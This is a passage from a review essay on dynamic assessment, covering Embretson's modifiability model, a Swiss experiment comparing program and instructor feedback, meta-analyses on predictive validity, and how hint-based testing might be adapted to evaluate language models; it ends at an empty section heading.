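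Embretson presents the model as an answer to three old paradoxes about change scores. The first is that gains are most reliable when the two tests correlate weakly, which normally suggests that they measure different things. In her model the second test does measure something extra, so a weaker correlation is expected. The second paradox is that equal raw gains mean different things at different starting levels, which the model also handles. It only partly resolves the third, which is that low scorers falsely tend to show larger gains. The new scale removes the part of this effect that comes from points of unequal size, but an unlucky first test still lowers the estimate of initial ability and raises the estimate of modifiability.

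In practice, the model's estimates may not differ much from ordinary gains. Embretson reports a correlation of 0.95 between the two in earlier data, so the model clarified what a gain means more than it changed how people ranked. It also cannot produce an estimate for someone who gets every question right or every question wrong, so she had to leave 78 recruits out of the analysis of accuracy.

The name "modifiability" overstates what the model measures, which is any change since the previous test, whether from a cue, practice, stress or the passage of time. All the recruits got the same training and there was no control group, so the 0.50 includes whatever they gained from practice. The model also keeps the difficulty of each question fixed across occasions, but in Embretson's results the training made questions that the recruits could answer without mentally folding the cube easier compared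 with the rest. The recruits seem to have been solving the test in a partly different way by the end, which is the problem Cronbach and Furby had warned about.

### Ability that changes after every question

Embretson's model lets ability change between tests. When the tester gives help inside a test, ability may change after each question. Truong, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Measurement Science Roadmap*, propose a general description of this for both students and AI systems. A person or system has some ability, meets a question and gives a response, and its ability afterwards is a function of those three things:

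ability after the question = L(ability before it, the question, the response)

L stands for learning within a session, though it also covers fatigue and practice. A second function, S, describes what happens between sessions, such as studying, forgetting or, for an AI system, further training. S depends only on the learner's ability at the end of the last session and on how that learner tends to change.

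This description suits graduated prompts better than free mediation. When hints come from a fixed list, the question and the response determine the hint, so L can include the hint's effect. With free mediation, the formula would need another term for what the examiner said.

Truong and colleagues leave the form of L open and list several candidates. The simplest moves ability in the direction that makes the latest response more likely. With the Rasch model, this means subtracting the probability of a right answer from the response (1 for right, 0 for wrong) and adding a fixed fraction of the difference to ability. If that fraction is 0.4, the ability of a child with a 50 per cent chance of answering correctly rises by 0.2 after a right answer and falls by 0.2 after a wrong one. That may suit a learner who gains confidence from success, but a dynamic tester expects the reverse, because the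 help comes after wrong answers. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that hints and worked examples probably need their own rules, and that researchers have hardly begun to study them.

Even with a better formula for L, the tester would still have to infer ability from right and wrong answers, and different explanations can fit the same answers. Suppose a girl solves four puzzles out of ten on Monday, gets help with some others, and solves seven out of ten on Thursday. Her whole gain may have come from the help. She may have learned little from it and then practised with her brother on Tuesday. Or she may have been able to solve nine by Monday afternoon and forgotten some of what she learned by Thursday. The two scores are the same in each case, so the tester cannot tell from them how much of the change belongs to L and how much to S.

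Truong and colleagues suggest three ways to separate them. The most practical is to insert probe questions without feedback. If the girl does a few new puzzles alone at the end of Monday's session and again at the start of Thursday's, the tester can see roughly what the help did and what happened afterwards. However, L also includes what people learn just from answering questions, so a probe can change the ability it measures. A few probes also make a short test, so the scores have a large error.

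Testers can also vary the length of sessions and the gaps between them. If gains grow with session length but stay the same whether the gap is one day or five, most of the change probably happens within sessions. Testers can instead assume that ability changes smoothly between sessions, which rules out some explanations. This requires no extra testing, but the conclusion is then only as reliable as the assumption. Truong and colleagues offer all three approaches as starting points, and nobody has yet worked out the exact conditions under which they are enough.

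A tester can avoid much of this difficulty with a language model, because a new conversation resets the model. But companies update models, sometimes under the same name, and the change may not be steady. Truong and colleagues estimated the ability of successive versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on a safety benchmark, using a scale like Rasch's. The estimate rose from −0.63 in January 2023 to 0.99 in June, then fell to 0.02 in November. A tester who had given that model a pretest in January and a second test with hints in June could easily have credited the hints with an improvement that came from the updates.

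## Experiments and follow-up studies with learners

A control group can show whether help during a test raises scores by more than practice does. To learn whether scores earned with help are useful, researchers also have to compare them with something outside the test, such as a child's school grades or how well the child reads a year later. The evidence that help raises scores is fairly strong, but the evidence that scores earned with help predict achievement better than ordinary scores is mixed.

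### The same feedback from a program and from a person

Büchli and colleagues studied both questions with their 16 figure puzzles, the Figural Analogies Learning Test. They analysed results from 279 Swiss children in 22 fifth- and sixth-grade classes, with an average age of 11. They randomly assigned the children within each class to one of three versions. Ninety children did the puzzles as a static test. Another 107 took the learning test on a tablet, which gave all the feedback. The remaining 82 used the same software with the sound off, while a trained instructor sat next to them and gave equivalent explanations aloud. About two weeks later, all the children took the static test.

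The feedback had four levels. After a first error on a practice puzzle, the child heard only that the answer was wrong and that they should look again. After a second, the child saw a video about that mistake, so a child who had put a dot in the wrong place got an explanation of the rule for the dot. After a third, a video explained every rule in the puzzle, and after a fourth, the child saw the right answer and had to think about why it was right. The videos used a similar puzzle, not the one the child was working on. The software shuffled the answer options between attempts, which made it harder to guess by elimination.

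On the retest, the static group solved 6.4 of the 16 puzzles on average. Children who had received feedback from the program solved 7.8, and children who had received it from an instructor solved 9.7. The static group had averaged 5.3 the first time, so practice probably added about one puzzle. The program group outscored the static group by 0.36 standard deviations, a small to medium effect. The instructor group outscored the static group by 0.84 standard deviations, a large effect, and the program group by 0.50.

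Büchli and colleagues think the children learned strategies they could apply to new problems. Their reason is that, before the retest, about two-thirds of those who took the learning test had not reached the hardest puzzles, which combine three rules. They may be right, but 12 of the 16 puzzles have only one or two rules, and better scores on those would be enough to explain the averages.

The instructors made a difference in the first session too. Children who worked with an instructor took an average of 35 per cent of the possible steps, compared with 48 per cent for children who worked with the program. The difference was almost 0.9 standard deviations, although the puzzles, the software and the content of the feedback were the same. A school that tested some children each way and read all the scores on one scale would wrongly conclude that the children with instructors learned much faster.

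The voice may not be the only reason. The instructors worked with one child at a time, while the other children sat in groups of up to five, wearing headphones. An experimenter was in the room in every condition but did not interact with the children in those groups. Büchli and colleagues suspect that the constant contact helped children persist when the puzzles got hard and made them pay attention to the feedback. Researchers could test this by having an adult sit with each child and offer encouragement while the program gives all the explanations.

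A program removes differences between instructors, but children may find it easier to ignore than a person. If so, its scores partly measure how well a child concentrates on a tablet, which is a different source of error from an examiner's mood or skill.

### Agreement with school grades

Büchli and colleagues expected the learning test to match school grades more closely than the static test did, since it also measures how a child responds to teaching. They averaged each child's grades in mathematics, German and a subject covering nature, people and society. The static test correlated with this average at 0.48, and the learning test at 0.47 when the program gave the feedback and 0.23 when an instructor did. On the retest, the correlations were 0.51, 0.43 and 0.30, in the same order.

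The version that produced the largest gains therefore had the weakest connection with grades. This may be partly luck. The researchers tested only whether the learning test did better than the static one, but a two-sided comparison of 0.48 and 0.23, with groups of this size, gives a p-value of about 0.06.

Büchli and colleagues offer two explanations. School grades depend partly on whether a child can keep working without an adult's attention. The static test and the program also require this, but the instructor may have compensated for it in children who couldn't. Alternatively, the instructor may have helped weaker pupils close a gap that still shows in their grades, in which case the test picked up potential that schools miss.

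The second explanation is hard to refute. If a strong correlation with grades counts as success for a learning test, and a weak one counts as a sign of hidden potential, then no correlation can count against the test. To test it, researchers would need to pick out the children who did well only with an instructor, give them more teaching of that kind, and see whether they overtake classmates with similar grades.

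The study compared test scores with grades from the previous year's report cards, so the correlations show how well each test agreed with results the children already had. A test of learning potential should do best at predicting later results, which the study did not collect.

When the researchers plotted the data, they noticed that children with very high grades seemed to account for much of the static test's correlation. They then left out everyone above one of three cut-offs on the Swiss scale, which runs from 1 to 6. The correlations between grades and the first test changed as follows:

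| Version of the test | All children | Grades up to 5.75 | Grades up to 5.5 | Grades up to 5.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| Feedback from the program | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| Feedback from an instructor | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.10 |

This looks like an advantage for the program among children with lower grades, whom schools also send for testing most often. But the researchers thought of the analysis only after seeing the data. They did not test the differences, because removing the top of the scale distorts correlations. The usual test would give a p-value of about 0.05 at the middle cut-off and much higher values at the other two. The advantage was also smaller on the retest, where the middle cut-off gave 0.36 for the program group and 0.24 for the static group.

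The pattern may have a simpler explanation. The puzzles were probably too hard without help to separate the weaker children from one another. Each puzzle had eight answer options, so a child who guessed throughout would get two right on average, and the static group averaged only 5.3. An easier static test might have separated the weaker children as well as feedback did.

### What larger collections of studies found

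In a 2001 meta-analysis, Swanson and Lussier combined 170 effect sizes from 30 studies to estimate how much performance changes when testers give feedback. Effects were larger for younger learners and underachievers, and smaller for children with learning disabilities. But when Swanson and Lussier considered all the factors together, a learner's ability group no longer predicted the size of the effect. The best predictors were the task and the kind of help. Effects were larger on visual and spatial tasks than on verbal ones, and larger when testers taught general strategies than when they used scaffolding or coaching.

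This finding is a reason not to treat a gain as purely a property of the learner, since another tester using another method might have produced a different gain. But the finding is about group averages in different studies, and two children who get the same help on the same task may still differ greatly in how much they gain.

Caffrey, Fuchs and Fuchs reviewed 24 studies in 2008 to find out whether dynamic tests predict achievement. Dynamic and static scores correlated about equally well with later achievement. But in statistical models that included both, the dynamic scores explained some differences between learners that the static scores missed, in mathematics, reading, writing and other areas.

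That is better evidence for dynamic testing than the equal correlations, but almost any second test would improve the prediction, because combining two tests averages out some of the error in each. Suppose a static test correlates with later achievement at 0.50, and so explains 25 per cent of the variance between learners. Adding an equally good static test that correlates with the first at 0.80 would raise this to about 28 per cent without measuring anything new. A dynamic test has to add more than a second static test would to show that the help itself matters.

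*Characteristics of dynamic assessments of word reading skills* (Wood, Biggs and Molnar, 2023), a more recent meta-analysis of early reading, combined 192 correlations from 35 studies with 6,683 children. On average, dynamic tests correlated with ordinary tests of word reading at 0.49 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.42 to 0.55). The average was 0.56 for tests of decoding (sounding out written words), 0.47 for tests of phonological awareness (hearing and manipulating the sounds in words) and 0.32 for tests of learning which symbol stands for which sound.

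These figures are respectable, but static tests predict reading about as well. The earlier syntheses that Wood and colleagues cite found correlations of 0.53 and 0.57 between static tests of decoding in kindergarten and later reading. They found correlations of about 0.42 for awareness of individual sounds and about 0.51 for knowledge of letters and their sounds, which is well above the dynamic figure for learning symbols. The comparison slightly favours the dynamic tests, because 76 of their 192 correlations came from children who took the dynamic and reading tests at around the same time, and current reading is easier to predict than later reading.

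Wood and colleagues also cite a review of 18 studies of what dynamic tests add to static ones. Dynamic tests of decoding and phonological awareness explained between 1 and 21 per cent more of the differences in later reading. A second static test might add as much as the low end of that range, but a gain near the high end would be very useful to a school. The gain a school can expect probably depends on the test and the children.

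One result supports Vygotsky's original reason for giving help. Dynamic tests with made-up words such as "meeb" correlated with reading at 0.63, compared with 0.45 for those with real words. Children can't have learned made-up words at home, so growing up with many books gives them less of an advantage.

### Prediction from scripted help and from free help

Caffrey, Fuchs and Fuchs also found that dynamic tests predicted achievement better when the help followed a script than when the examiner adapted it freely. They called scripted feedback "noncontingent" and freely adapted feedback "contingent." Wood and colleagues report the finding correctly in their introduction but swap the terms in their discussion, which reverses the result.

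The finding makes sense, because differences between examiners add error to the results of free help, which lowers their correlation with anything the children do later. Free help may still be a good way to plan lessons, even though it predicts poorly. An examiner who works out why a child is failing and tells a good teacher may prevent the failure that a test would have predicted.

The newer meta-analysis can't settle the matter, because all the word-reading tests that Wood and colleagues found used scripted help, and they could only compare kinds of script. Tests with graduated prompts correlated with reading at 0.54, and tests that taught first and then retested at 0.36, a statistically significant difference. Wood and colleagues suggest that examiners differed more from one another during the teaching phase. But several of the teach-and-retest studies were about learning symbols for sounds,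 the skill with the weakest correlations, so the format may explain only part of the gap.

They also found that tests given in person correlated with reading at 0.51, and tests given by computer at 0.39. The difference was not significant, and they conclude that computer-based tests are a valid alternative. This is too confident, because the confidence interval for in-person tests ran from 0.23 to 0.91, so the difference could be large. The computer group also included tests that human examiners gave over a video link, so the comparison does not show what happens when a program replaces the examiner. The Swiss experiment is much better evidence on that point. In that experiment, the program's scores agreed more closely with school achievement than the instructors' scores did.

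### How reliable the tests are

Researchers often estimate a test's reliability by its internal consistency, which measures how strongly answers to different questions correlate. This puts dynamic tests at a disadvantage, because help with one question is supposed to change the answer to the next. The 16 main puzzles of the Swiss learning test had an internal consistency of 0.65, compared with 0.78 when they were given as a static test and 0.85 on the static retest. Adding the practice puzzles raised the learning test's internal consistency to 0.77, but no child had done both of the practice puzzles in certain pairs, so the researchers had to smooth the data and advised caution.

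Low reliability weakens a test's correlations with other measures. A standard correction raises the static test's correlation with grades from 0.48 to 0.55, and that of the program's version from 0.47 to 0.59. Measurement error might therefore have hidden a small advantage for the program. It can't explain the instructors' low correlation, which the correction raises only from 0.23 to 0.28.

*Static and Dynamic Assessment of Intelligence in ADHD Subtypes* (Fabio, Towey and Caprì, 2022) gives a better figure for the stability of scores. Its dynamic test has seven learning problems and seven transfer problems, which add a new rule. Children earn more points by using fewer of the five aids. In an earlier sample of 287 children, scores from two sessions a month apart correlated at 0.71. The static version of the Swiss puzzles had the same correlation over two weeks, so a score based on help can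 apparently be as stable as an ordinary one.

Fabio and colleagues also report an internal consistency of 0.97 for the whole test, and of 0.88 and 0.86 for its two halves. These figures cannot all be correct, because even if the halves ranked and spaced the children identically, the internal consistency of the whole test could not exceed about 0.94. That would still be excellent.

They used the test to compare 34 children with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and 27 children without it. They concluded that children with the combined type, which involves both inattention and hyperactivity, have low static scores and high dynamic ones. The averages do not support the claim about high dynamic scores, because the combined group scored 44.0 on the dynamic test, below the 48.7 of the children without ADHD and close to the 43.2 of the inattentive group. The better evidence is that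 8 of the 12 children in the combined group fell into a higher category on the dynamic test than on the intelligence test, compared with 7 of the 27 children without ADHD. This result justifies a larger study, but the group is too small for clinics to use the finding yet.

Other high figures describe only the unaided parts of a dynamic test. Vogelaar and colleagues found internal consistencies of 0.93 to 0.96 for the tests that children took before and after training. In *Dynamic Testing in a Heterogeneous Clinical Sample*, the 2025 study of psychiatric patients, tests half as long had internal consistencies of 0.79 before training and 0.81 to 0.91 after it. These figures show that both sets of puzzles measured something consistently, but not that the number of hints a person needs is a reliable score.

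In the clinical study, the first and second tests correlated at 0.61 for patients who had received hints, 0.88 for those who had only practised and 0.80 for those who had done neither. The lower correlation with hints may mean that they helped some patients more than others, but with so few patients the differences were not significant. The researchers also lost 22 per cent of the data through technical faults and patients who gave up. They had planned 20 to 30 minutes for each phase, but some patients took up to two and a half hours in all.

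None of these figures measures whether two examiners would give the same child the same score. Internal consistency and retests cannot reveal that an examiner is too generous with every child, because that examiner's scores may still be consistent.

### The verdict of unfulfilled potential

Critics have long asked for better evidence. Grigorenko and Sternberg reviewed dynamic testing in 1998 and found the idea more convincing than the data. They wanted larger studies and results that other laboratories could repeat.

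Jens Beckmann, who later worked on the Swiss experiment, argued in 2014 that dynamic testing can't be valid or invalid in general because it is, as Du and Beckmann quote him, "a methodological approach to psychometric assessment". Researchers have to say what a particular test measures, in whom and for what purpose, and check whether it predicts the relevant behaviour better than existing tests. Tests of "learning ability", "modifiability" and "learning potential" may not measure the same thing.

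The reading studies support him. Wood and colleagues attribute about 62 per cent of the variation in their 192 correlations to differences between studies, 30 per cent to differences between results within the same study, and only 8 per cent to chance. The average correlation of 0.49 is therefore a poor guide to how well any one test will do.

Beckmann also thought that a dynamic test could be an improvement without a higher overall correlation, if it found more of the children who need help and raised no more false alarms. Suppose 20 of the 100 children in a year group will fall behind in reading. A static test identifies 12 of them but also flags 16 children who would have been fine. A dynamic test that identified 16 of the 20, and still flagged only 16 of the others, would be clearly better for the school, although the correlation across all 100 children might barely change. This standard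 is sensible, but it also protects the approach as a whole, because each failure counts against only one test.

Elliott and colleagues were more interested in whether dynamic assessment helps children. In 2003, Elliott called for studies in which an assessment leads to recommendations that teachers find meaningful and act on, and the children then make progress they probably would not have made otherwise. Fifteen years later, he and his co-authors called the method's potential unfulfilled because they found that nobody had published such a study, supporters still relied mainly on case reports, and few educational psychologists used the method.

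Elliott and colleagues also doubted one of the main theories of how an assessment could improve teaching. Feuerstein and others hoped that examiners could find weaknesses in a child's thinking, that training could repair them, and that school results would then improve. Elliott and colleagues cite a 2013 review by Kearns and Fuchs of 50 studies of such training for struggling learners. Few of the programmes worked, and fewer still worked without ordinary academic teaching alongside. Children often got better at the exercises, but the improvement did not carry over to the classroom.

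The Swiss experiment is more carefully controlled than a case report, but it does not change this conclusion, because it ended with a retest on the same 16 puzzles and nobody used the children's scores to decide how to teach them.

Whether a school changes its teaching after a dynamic test affects whether the test can predict anything. In an example imagined by Elliott and colleagues, the school of a pupil named Olivia changed nothing. A follow-up study that leaves teaching as it was will tend to favour the static test, even if the dynamic test was right about what children like Olivia could have done. A fairer study would give a large group of children both tests, then randomly choose half of them to receive the kind of help that had worked during the dynamic test. If the dynamic test measures potential, its scores should predict progress better among the children who got the help than among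 those who did not.

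## Arguments for testing machines this way, and where the comparison with learners fails

Dynamic testing has a mixed record with people, partly because examiners are expensive and differ from one another. A program can test a machine thousands of times at little cost and treat it the same way each time, so the method might suit machines better than it suits children. Legg and Hutter (2007) suggested this in *Universal Intelligence*, a paper that tried to define intelligence for any system, from a simple learning program to a person.

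### Legg and Hutter's automated tester

Legg and Hutter discuss dynamic testing, citing a 2002 book edited by Sternberg and Grigorenko. They agree that static tests can underrate a fast learner with little schooling, and they describe the tester in a dynamic test as a kind of teacher. They list two drawbacks, the large amount of interaction required and the danger of tester bias, and think a formal test for machines could overcome both by "automating the role of the tester".

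They write little more about dynamic testing, but the idea shapes their definition of intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The agent is whatever takes the test, and the environment is a program that does the tester's job. At each step the agent chooses an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, a number that shows how well the agent is doing.

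In one of their examples, an agent is rewarded for correctly guessing how many of two tossed coins will land heads. If each coin lands heads nine times out of ten, an agent that guesses "one" for ten rounds, detects the bias and switches to "two" will win about 75 rounds out of 100. An agent that always guesses "two" will win about 81 without learning anything. But if the coins favour tails just as strongly, the first agent will switch to "zero" and still win about 75 rounds, while the second will win about one. The definition needs a wide range of environments because no fixed habit does well in all of them, so a high total requires learning.

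The formal version adds up the agent's results:

universal intelligence = sum over all environments of 2^(−K) × expected total reward

K is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so simple environments count most. Nobody can calculate K exactly in general, so this definition is not yet a test.

The definition includes the repeated feedback of a dynamic test and the need to adapt to it. It leaves out hints and explanations, since a reward shows whether an action went well but not why. Children in the Swiss experiment got about this much help after their first error, when they heard only that the answer was wrong. The definition also has no pretest, gain score or count of how much help was given.

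Automated testing removes the influence of an examiner's moods and favouritism, but someone still has to choose the programming language used to measure K. Suppose the shortest description of one environment takes 3 bits in one language, and that of another takes 6. The first environment then has a weight of 1/8 and the second 1/64. An agent that earns 0.9 in the first and 0.1 in the second scores about 0.11 on this pair, while an agent with the opposite results scores about 0.03. A language that swaps the two lengths would reverse the agents' scores. Legg and Hutter admit that the choice can change how agents compare, though they expect it to matter little for highly intelligent ones. Automation therefore moves some of the bias into a technical choice, but this is still an improvement because other researchers can see the choice and repeat the calculation with a different one.

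Automation also has a drawback that Legg and Hutter mention only for written tests. When the tester and test-taker have little contact, the tester may not notice that the test-taker has poor eyesight or doesn't understand the language. A similar problem affected the psychiatric patients whose correct drawings a program failed to recognise.

### The anytime test

In *Measuring universal intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) tried to turn Legg and Hutter's definition into a usable test. They pointed out that under its weights, the 16 or so simplest environments would count for about 95 per cent of the score. Their "anytime test" instead begins with easy environments, then moves to harder ones and allows more time as the test-taker succeeds. The tester can stop at any point and get a rough score, which becomes more accurate the longer the test runs.

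In one of Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's sample environments, an agent moves around a nine-by-nine grid where two objects, Good and Evil, follow repeating paths. The reward is 1/(distance to Good + 1) − 1/(distance to Evil + 1), so an agent on the same cell as Good, with Evil five cells away, gets 1 − 1/6, or about 0.83. The agent has to work out from the rewards which object to follow. They also require that random moves earn zero on average, so that an agent can't build up a good score just by being active.

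This test keeps the feedback and adds a tester that adjusts the difficulty and the time to the individual, but not the help. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe take the idea of interactive testing from Legg and Hutter, and from a proposal Hernández-Orallo published in 2000. That proposal was to set exercises one at a time and give the right answer after each guess, which is closer to the cake format than either later design. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe cite no work on dynamic testing with people. They cite four works that Embretson wrote or co-wrote, but not her papers on modifiability.

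They would accept an AI examiner, provided it is clear how it operates, so that nobody suspects it of favouring some test-takers. A fixed program can meet this condition, but it would be much harder to meet with a language model that makes up its own hints, because even the model's developers can't fully explain why it gives one hint rather than another.

Researchers gave an early version of the test to people and to some standard learning programs, and *On the universality of cognitive tests* (2013) concludes that this version did not measure intelligence properly. Defining the tester's job precisely can standardise a test, but researchers still have to check what the score measures.

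### Chollet's efficiency of learning

François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, put the cost of learning into the definition itself. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can buy almost any skill with enough training data or build it in by hand. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill at new tasks. Leaving out the weights and averages, his formula for one task is:

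difficulty of generalising to the task ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

If two systems with the same prior knowledge reach the same level of skill, one after ten examples and the other after ten thousand, the first is more intelligent.

Chollet's measure of intelligence resembles graduated prompts, in which a learner who needs fewer hints scores better. It accounts for what the learner received along the way, which Legg and Hutter's measure does not. But Chollet's measure lowers the score for experience of every kind, whereas a dynamic tester lowers it only for help given after a failure. Chollet bases his argument on developmental psychology and information theory, not on research on dynamic testing.

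Chollet's benchmark, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, uses little of the interaction that his definition allows. The test-taker sees a few solved examples of a coloured-grid puzzle and must produce the answer for a new grid. The original rules allowed three attempts and revealed only whether each was correct. A later version, ARC-AGI-3, is interactive. The formula is also hard to apply to language models, because testers seldom know exactly what was in the training data. They can make up new puzzles to limit the effect of prior knowledge, but they can't reliably measure that knowledge.

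### Giving models the practice that people get

A more modest argument for helping models during tests comes from comparisons with people. Lakretz and colleagues reported in 2022 that people did better than language models on sentences with clauses nested inside one another. In "The keys that the man that the girls know holds are old", for example, each verb has to agree with the right noun, and "are" must agree with "keys", nine words earlier. According to *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024), Andrew Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models got the sentences with no introduction.

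Lampinen gave the models a few examples first, to match what the people had received. The models then did as well as the people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced. At least part of the original gap therefore came from how the researchers ran the test. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, still lists this kind of mismatch as a way comparisons can go wrong. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) warns of a related mistake, excusing people's errors as slips while counting the same errors by a model as proof that it lacks the ability.

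It is hard to say what the exact equivalent of a person's training session would be for a model. A model may learn less from a few examples in a prompt than a person learns from practice with feedback, or the examples may give it a pattern to copy. Researchers can partly address this by testing both people and models with and without practice and reporting all four results. These would also show whether practice helps models far more than people, which would be a useful finding in itself.

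Lampinen's result is a good reason to give models practice before a test. Ordinary intelligence tests often start with practice questions too, but the examiner stops helping once everyone understands the task, and the score depends only on what follows. Dynamic assessment needs a separate justification because the tester keeps helping after that point.

One possible reason to test models interactively is that people use them in conversation. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026), in *Machine Psychometrics*, accept that fixed questions make results easier to reproduce, but argue that a model may answer single questions well and still behave badly in a long collaboration. They want repeated tests that adapt to the model, and a profile of its behaviour instead of a rank. Their profile is fairly close to Feuerstein's, but many of their tests put the model under pressure instead of helping it,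 for example with a user who is confident and wrong.

Dynamic testers of language models should include a few misleading hints to see whether the model checks a hint before using it. If all the hints are good, a model that follows every suggestion will do very well, and a tester may mistake this for understanding. Misleading a child would be unkind and might damage the child's trust in the examiner, but a tester can give the misleading hints to a separate copy of the model.

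### Choosing questions without giving help

Researchers sometimes call a test adaptive even when the tester gives no help. In adaptive item selection, a program chooses each question based on earlier answers. Zhuang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, recommend this for AI systems. If a model fails a question of difficulty 0.8 and correctly answers one of 0.6, its ability probably lies in between, so a question near 0.7 will reveal more than a very easy or hard one. The main benefit is a shorter test. Zhuang and colleagues report that running one model through HELM, a large collection of benchmarks, takes more than 4,000 GPU hours, and that other researchers estimated models' scores on the MMLU benchmark from 100 selected questions.

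Like the basic Rasch model, the method assumes a fixed ability. Zhuang and colleagues defend this assumption for short tests in which the test-taker can't learn anything new, and it is also safe for a language model that gets each question in a new conversation. The program would need a model of changing ability, like the one Truong and colleagues propose, to interpret an answer given after a hint.

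Adaptive testing and dynamic assessment can still work together. An adaptive test would have found, with fewer questions, that both of Vygotsky's ten-year-olds had a mental age of eight, and would then have stopped. A tester could use one to find where a model begins to fail and give hints from there on, to avoid giving hints on problems the model can already solve or has no chance of solving.

### Copies instead of control groups

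A tester can restart a language model from the same state as often as necessary, and so find out how it would have done without a hint. A control group can't show this for an individual child. Legg and Hutter wanted to reset agents between environments so that an agent could not cheat by learning the order in which the environments came. Resetting also lets a dynamic tester give each level of help to a copy that has had no earlier help.

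Suppose a tester gives one puzzle to four groups of 100 copies of a model. In these groups, 20 copies solve it without help, 24 with only a vague hint, 70 with only a specific hint, and 50 with both hints. The specific hint clearly helps and the vague one does almost nothing alone, but the vague hint seems to make the specific one less effective. A tester who gives a child the two hints in order could never find this out, because the child always hears the vague hint first.

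Testing each condition on a fresh copy of the model removes practice effects, because no copy has been given the puzzle before. The tester can also repeat each condition until the chance error is small, which avoids much of the problem with gain scores because they no longer depend on a single pretest. Children can't be tested repeatedly in this way because they remember earlier attempts. The tester does have to switch off any feature that carries memories between conversations and check that the company hasn't updated the model during testing.

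Testing 100 copies of a model still tests only one learner. It gives a precise measure of how that model responds to a hint, but doesn't establish whether the test can separate good learners from poor ones. Estimating reliability in the usual sense requires many different models, and the available ones are often closely related, with similar designs and training data. Someone who only wants to choose between two models doesn't need that estimate and can compare their success rates directly.

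Testing separate copies also doesn't show how learning builds up over a session. To measure that, testers have to run some copies through the whole series of hints and puzzles and start others at different points for comparison.

### What a model's gain can mean

A hint affects a language model only through the context. *Investigating the Zone of Proximal Development of Language Models for In-Context Learning* (2025) borrows Vygotsky's term on this basis, defining a model's zone as the set of questions on which demonstrations in the prompt can improve its performance. This differs from Vygotsky's zone, which was a distance between two levels, but the larger difficulty is that demonstrations can improve performance for several reasons.

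A model may simply have lacked information about the task. For example, it might have known how to transform the figures in a puzzle but not whether to describe the answer or draw it. Legg and Hutter noticed this problem in experiments with animals, where the researcher can't explain the goal and has to guide the animal with food, which mixes learning what the task is with learning how to do it. With language models, the tester can usually fix this by giving every copy, including those that get no hints, full instructions and an example of a correctly formatted answer.

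Help may also let a model use an ability it already had. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experiment in which Hu and Frank tested whether models could tell "every child has studied" from "every child have studied". When asked which sentence was better, the models often did worse than when the researchers compared the probabilities the models gave each sentence. The question added a demand that had little to do with grammar. In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024), Hu and Frank treat producing an answer as more demanding than choosing one from a list, and note that children, too, often understand a form of language before they can produce it. A hint that turns an open question into a choice may therefore raise the score without teaching the model anything.

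Extra computation can have the same effect. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that was given a sentence about making lamps by putting glow sticks in jars. The writer needed larger jars because something was too big, and the model had to fill in what it was. After a few steps of internal computation its top answer was "jars", and after more steps, with no new information, it was "glow sticks", which is correct. A hint that makes a model write out a longer chain of reasoning may help for the same reason, whatever the hint says. To check, the tester can give some copies a neutral message of the same length, such as a request to look at the problem again, and allow all copies the same amount of reasoning.

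If the gain remains after these checks and carries over to new puzzles with the same rule, in-context learning is the most likely explanation. The tester should make up the rule, since a hint about a familiar one may only bring out something the model learned in training. In-context learning is enough for someone who wants help with a single long task, but it doesn't support a claim about improvement that outlasts the conversation.

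It is not always clear which abilities a test is supposed to measure. Webb and colleagues found that language models could match or beat average people at puzzles about strings of letters, such as working out how ABC became ABE and changing another string in the same way. Lewis and Mitchell then found that the models did worse when the alphabet was shuffled, and took this as evidence against a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the new puzzles required counting, which the models of the time did badly unless they could run code.

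If a model solves the shuffled puzzles once it can run code, one side can say that the code removed an irrelevant obstacle, and the other that it did part of the reasoning. Millière and Rathkopf favour the first reading. They count a demand as irrelevant if it lowers performance and is conceptually independent of the ability being tested. This rule is sensible, but it doesn't settle this case, because keeping track of positions in an unfamiliar order is arguably part of solving the analogy. Testers should decide before the test which kinds of help they will treat as removing obstacles, because otherwise they can explain away almost any failure.

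### No age norms and no later schooling

Vygotsky could measure his zones in years because he knew what children of each age could normally do. Language models have no such norms. Legg and Hutter point out that an IQ compares a person with a group, and that some machines may be many orders of magnitude better than others, while the whole group keeps changing. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe add that machines have no species or uniform population to sample. Zhuang and colleagues do scale ability against a population of models, so that a score of 1.6 means 1.6 standard deviations above average. But the average depends on which models they include, and it changes considerably from year to year.

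A tester can get a steadier scale from task difficulty. If successive tests share some questions, those questions can link the results, even when the models are new. The zone is then the distance between the difficulty a model reaches alone and the difficulty it reaches with a given set of hints. This works as long as the shared questions stay out of the training data.

Legg and Hutter's measure of complexity doesn't always match difficulty, although it seems a more neutral scale. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe give the example of Go, which has very simple rules but is very hard to play well. A scale based on people's results would be easier to understand. A tester could report, for example, that a model needed two hints on puzzles where most adults needed four. That would show how the model compares with people, but not its stage of development, because a model doesn't develop through the same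 stages as a child.

Researchers can also validate tests of children by checking whether they predict school results. Legg and Hutter remark that even for animals it is unclear what the equivalent of school results would be, and that if the measure were number of offspring, bacteria might count as the most intelligent life on earth. A language model has no later school results to predict either, and its developer may replace it before anyone could complete a long follow-up study.

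The best substitute is probably the work that people want the model to do. Suppose a company wants a model to write software and correct it after comments from a reviewer. It could give 20 models an ordinary programming test and a test with hints, and see which score better predicts how many tasks each model finishes with a reviewer's help. It could also give the same tasks to fresh copies that get no comments. As in a study that gives only some pupils extra help, the test with hints should have a larger advantage in predicting results with a reviewer than without one. The company could put every model through both conditions, whereas a pupil can be in only one group.

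## Experiments that give language models measured help

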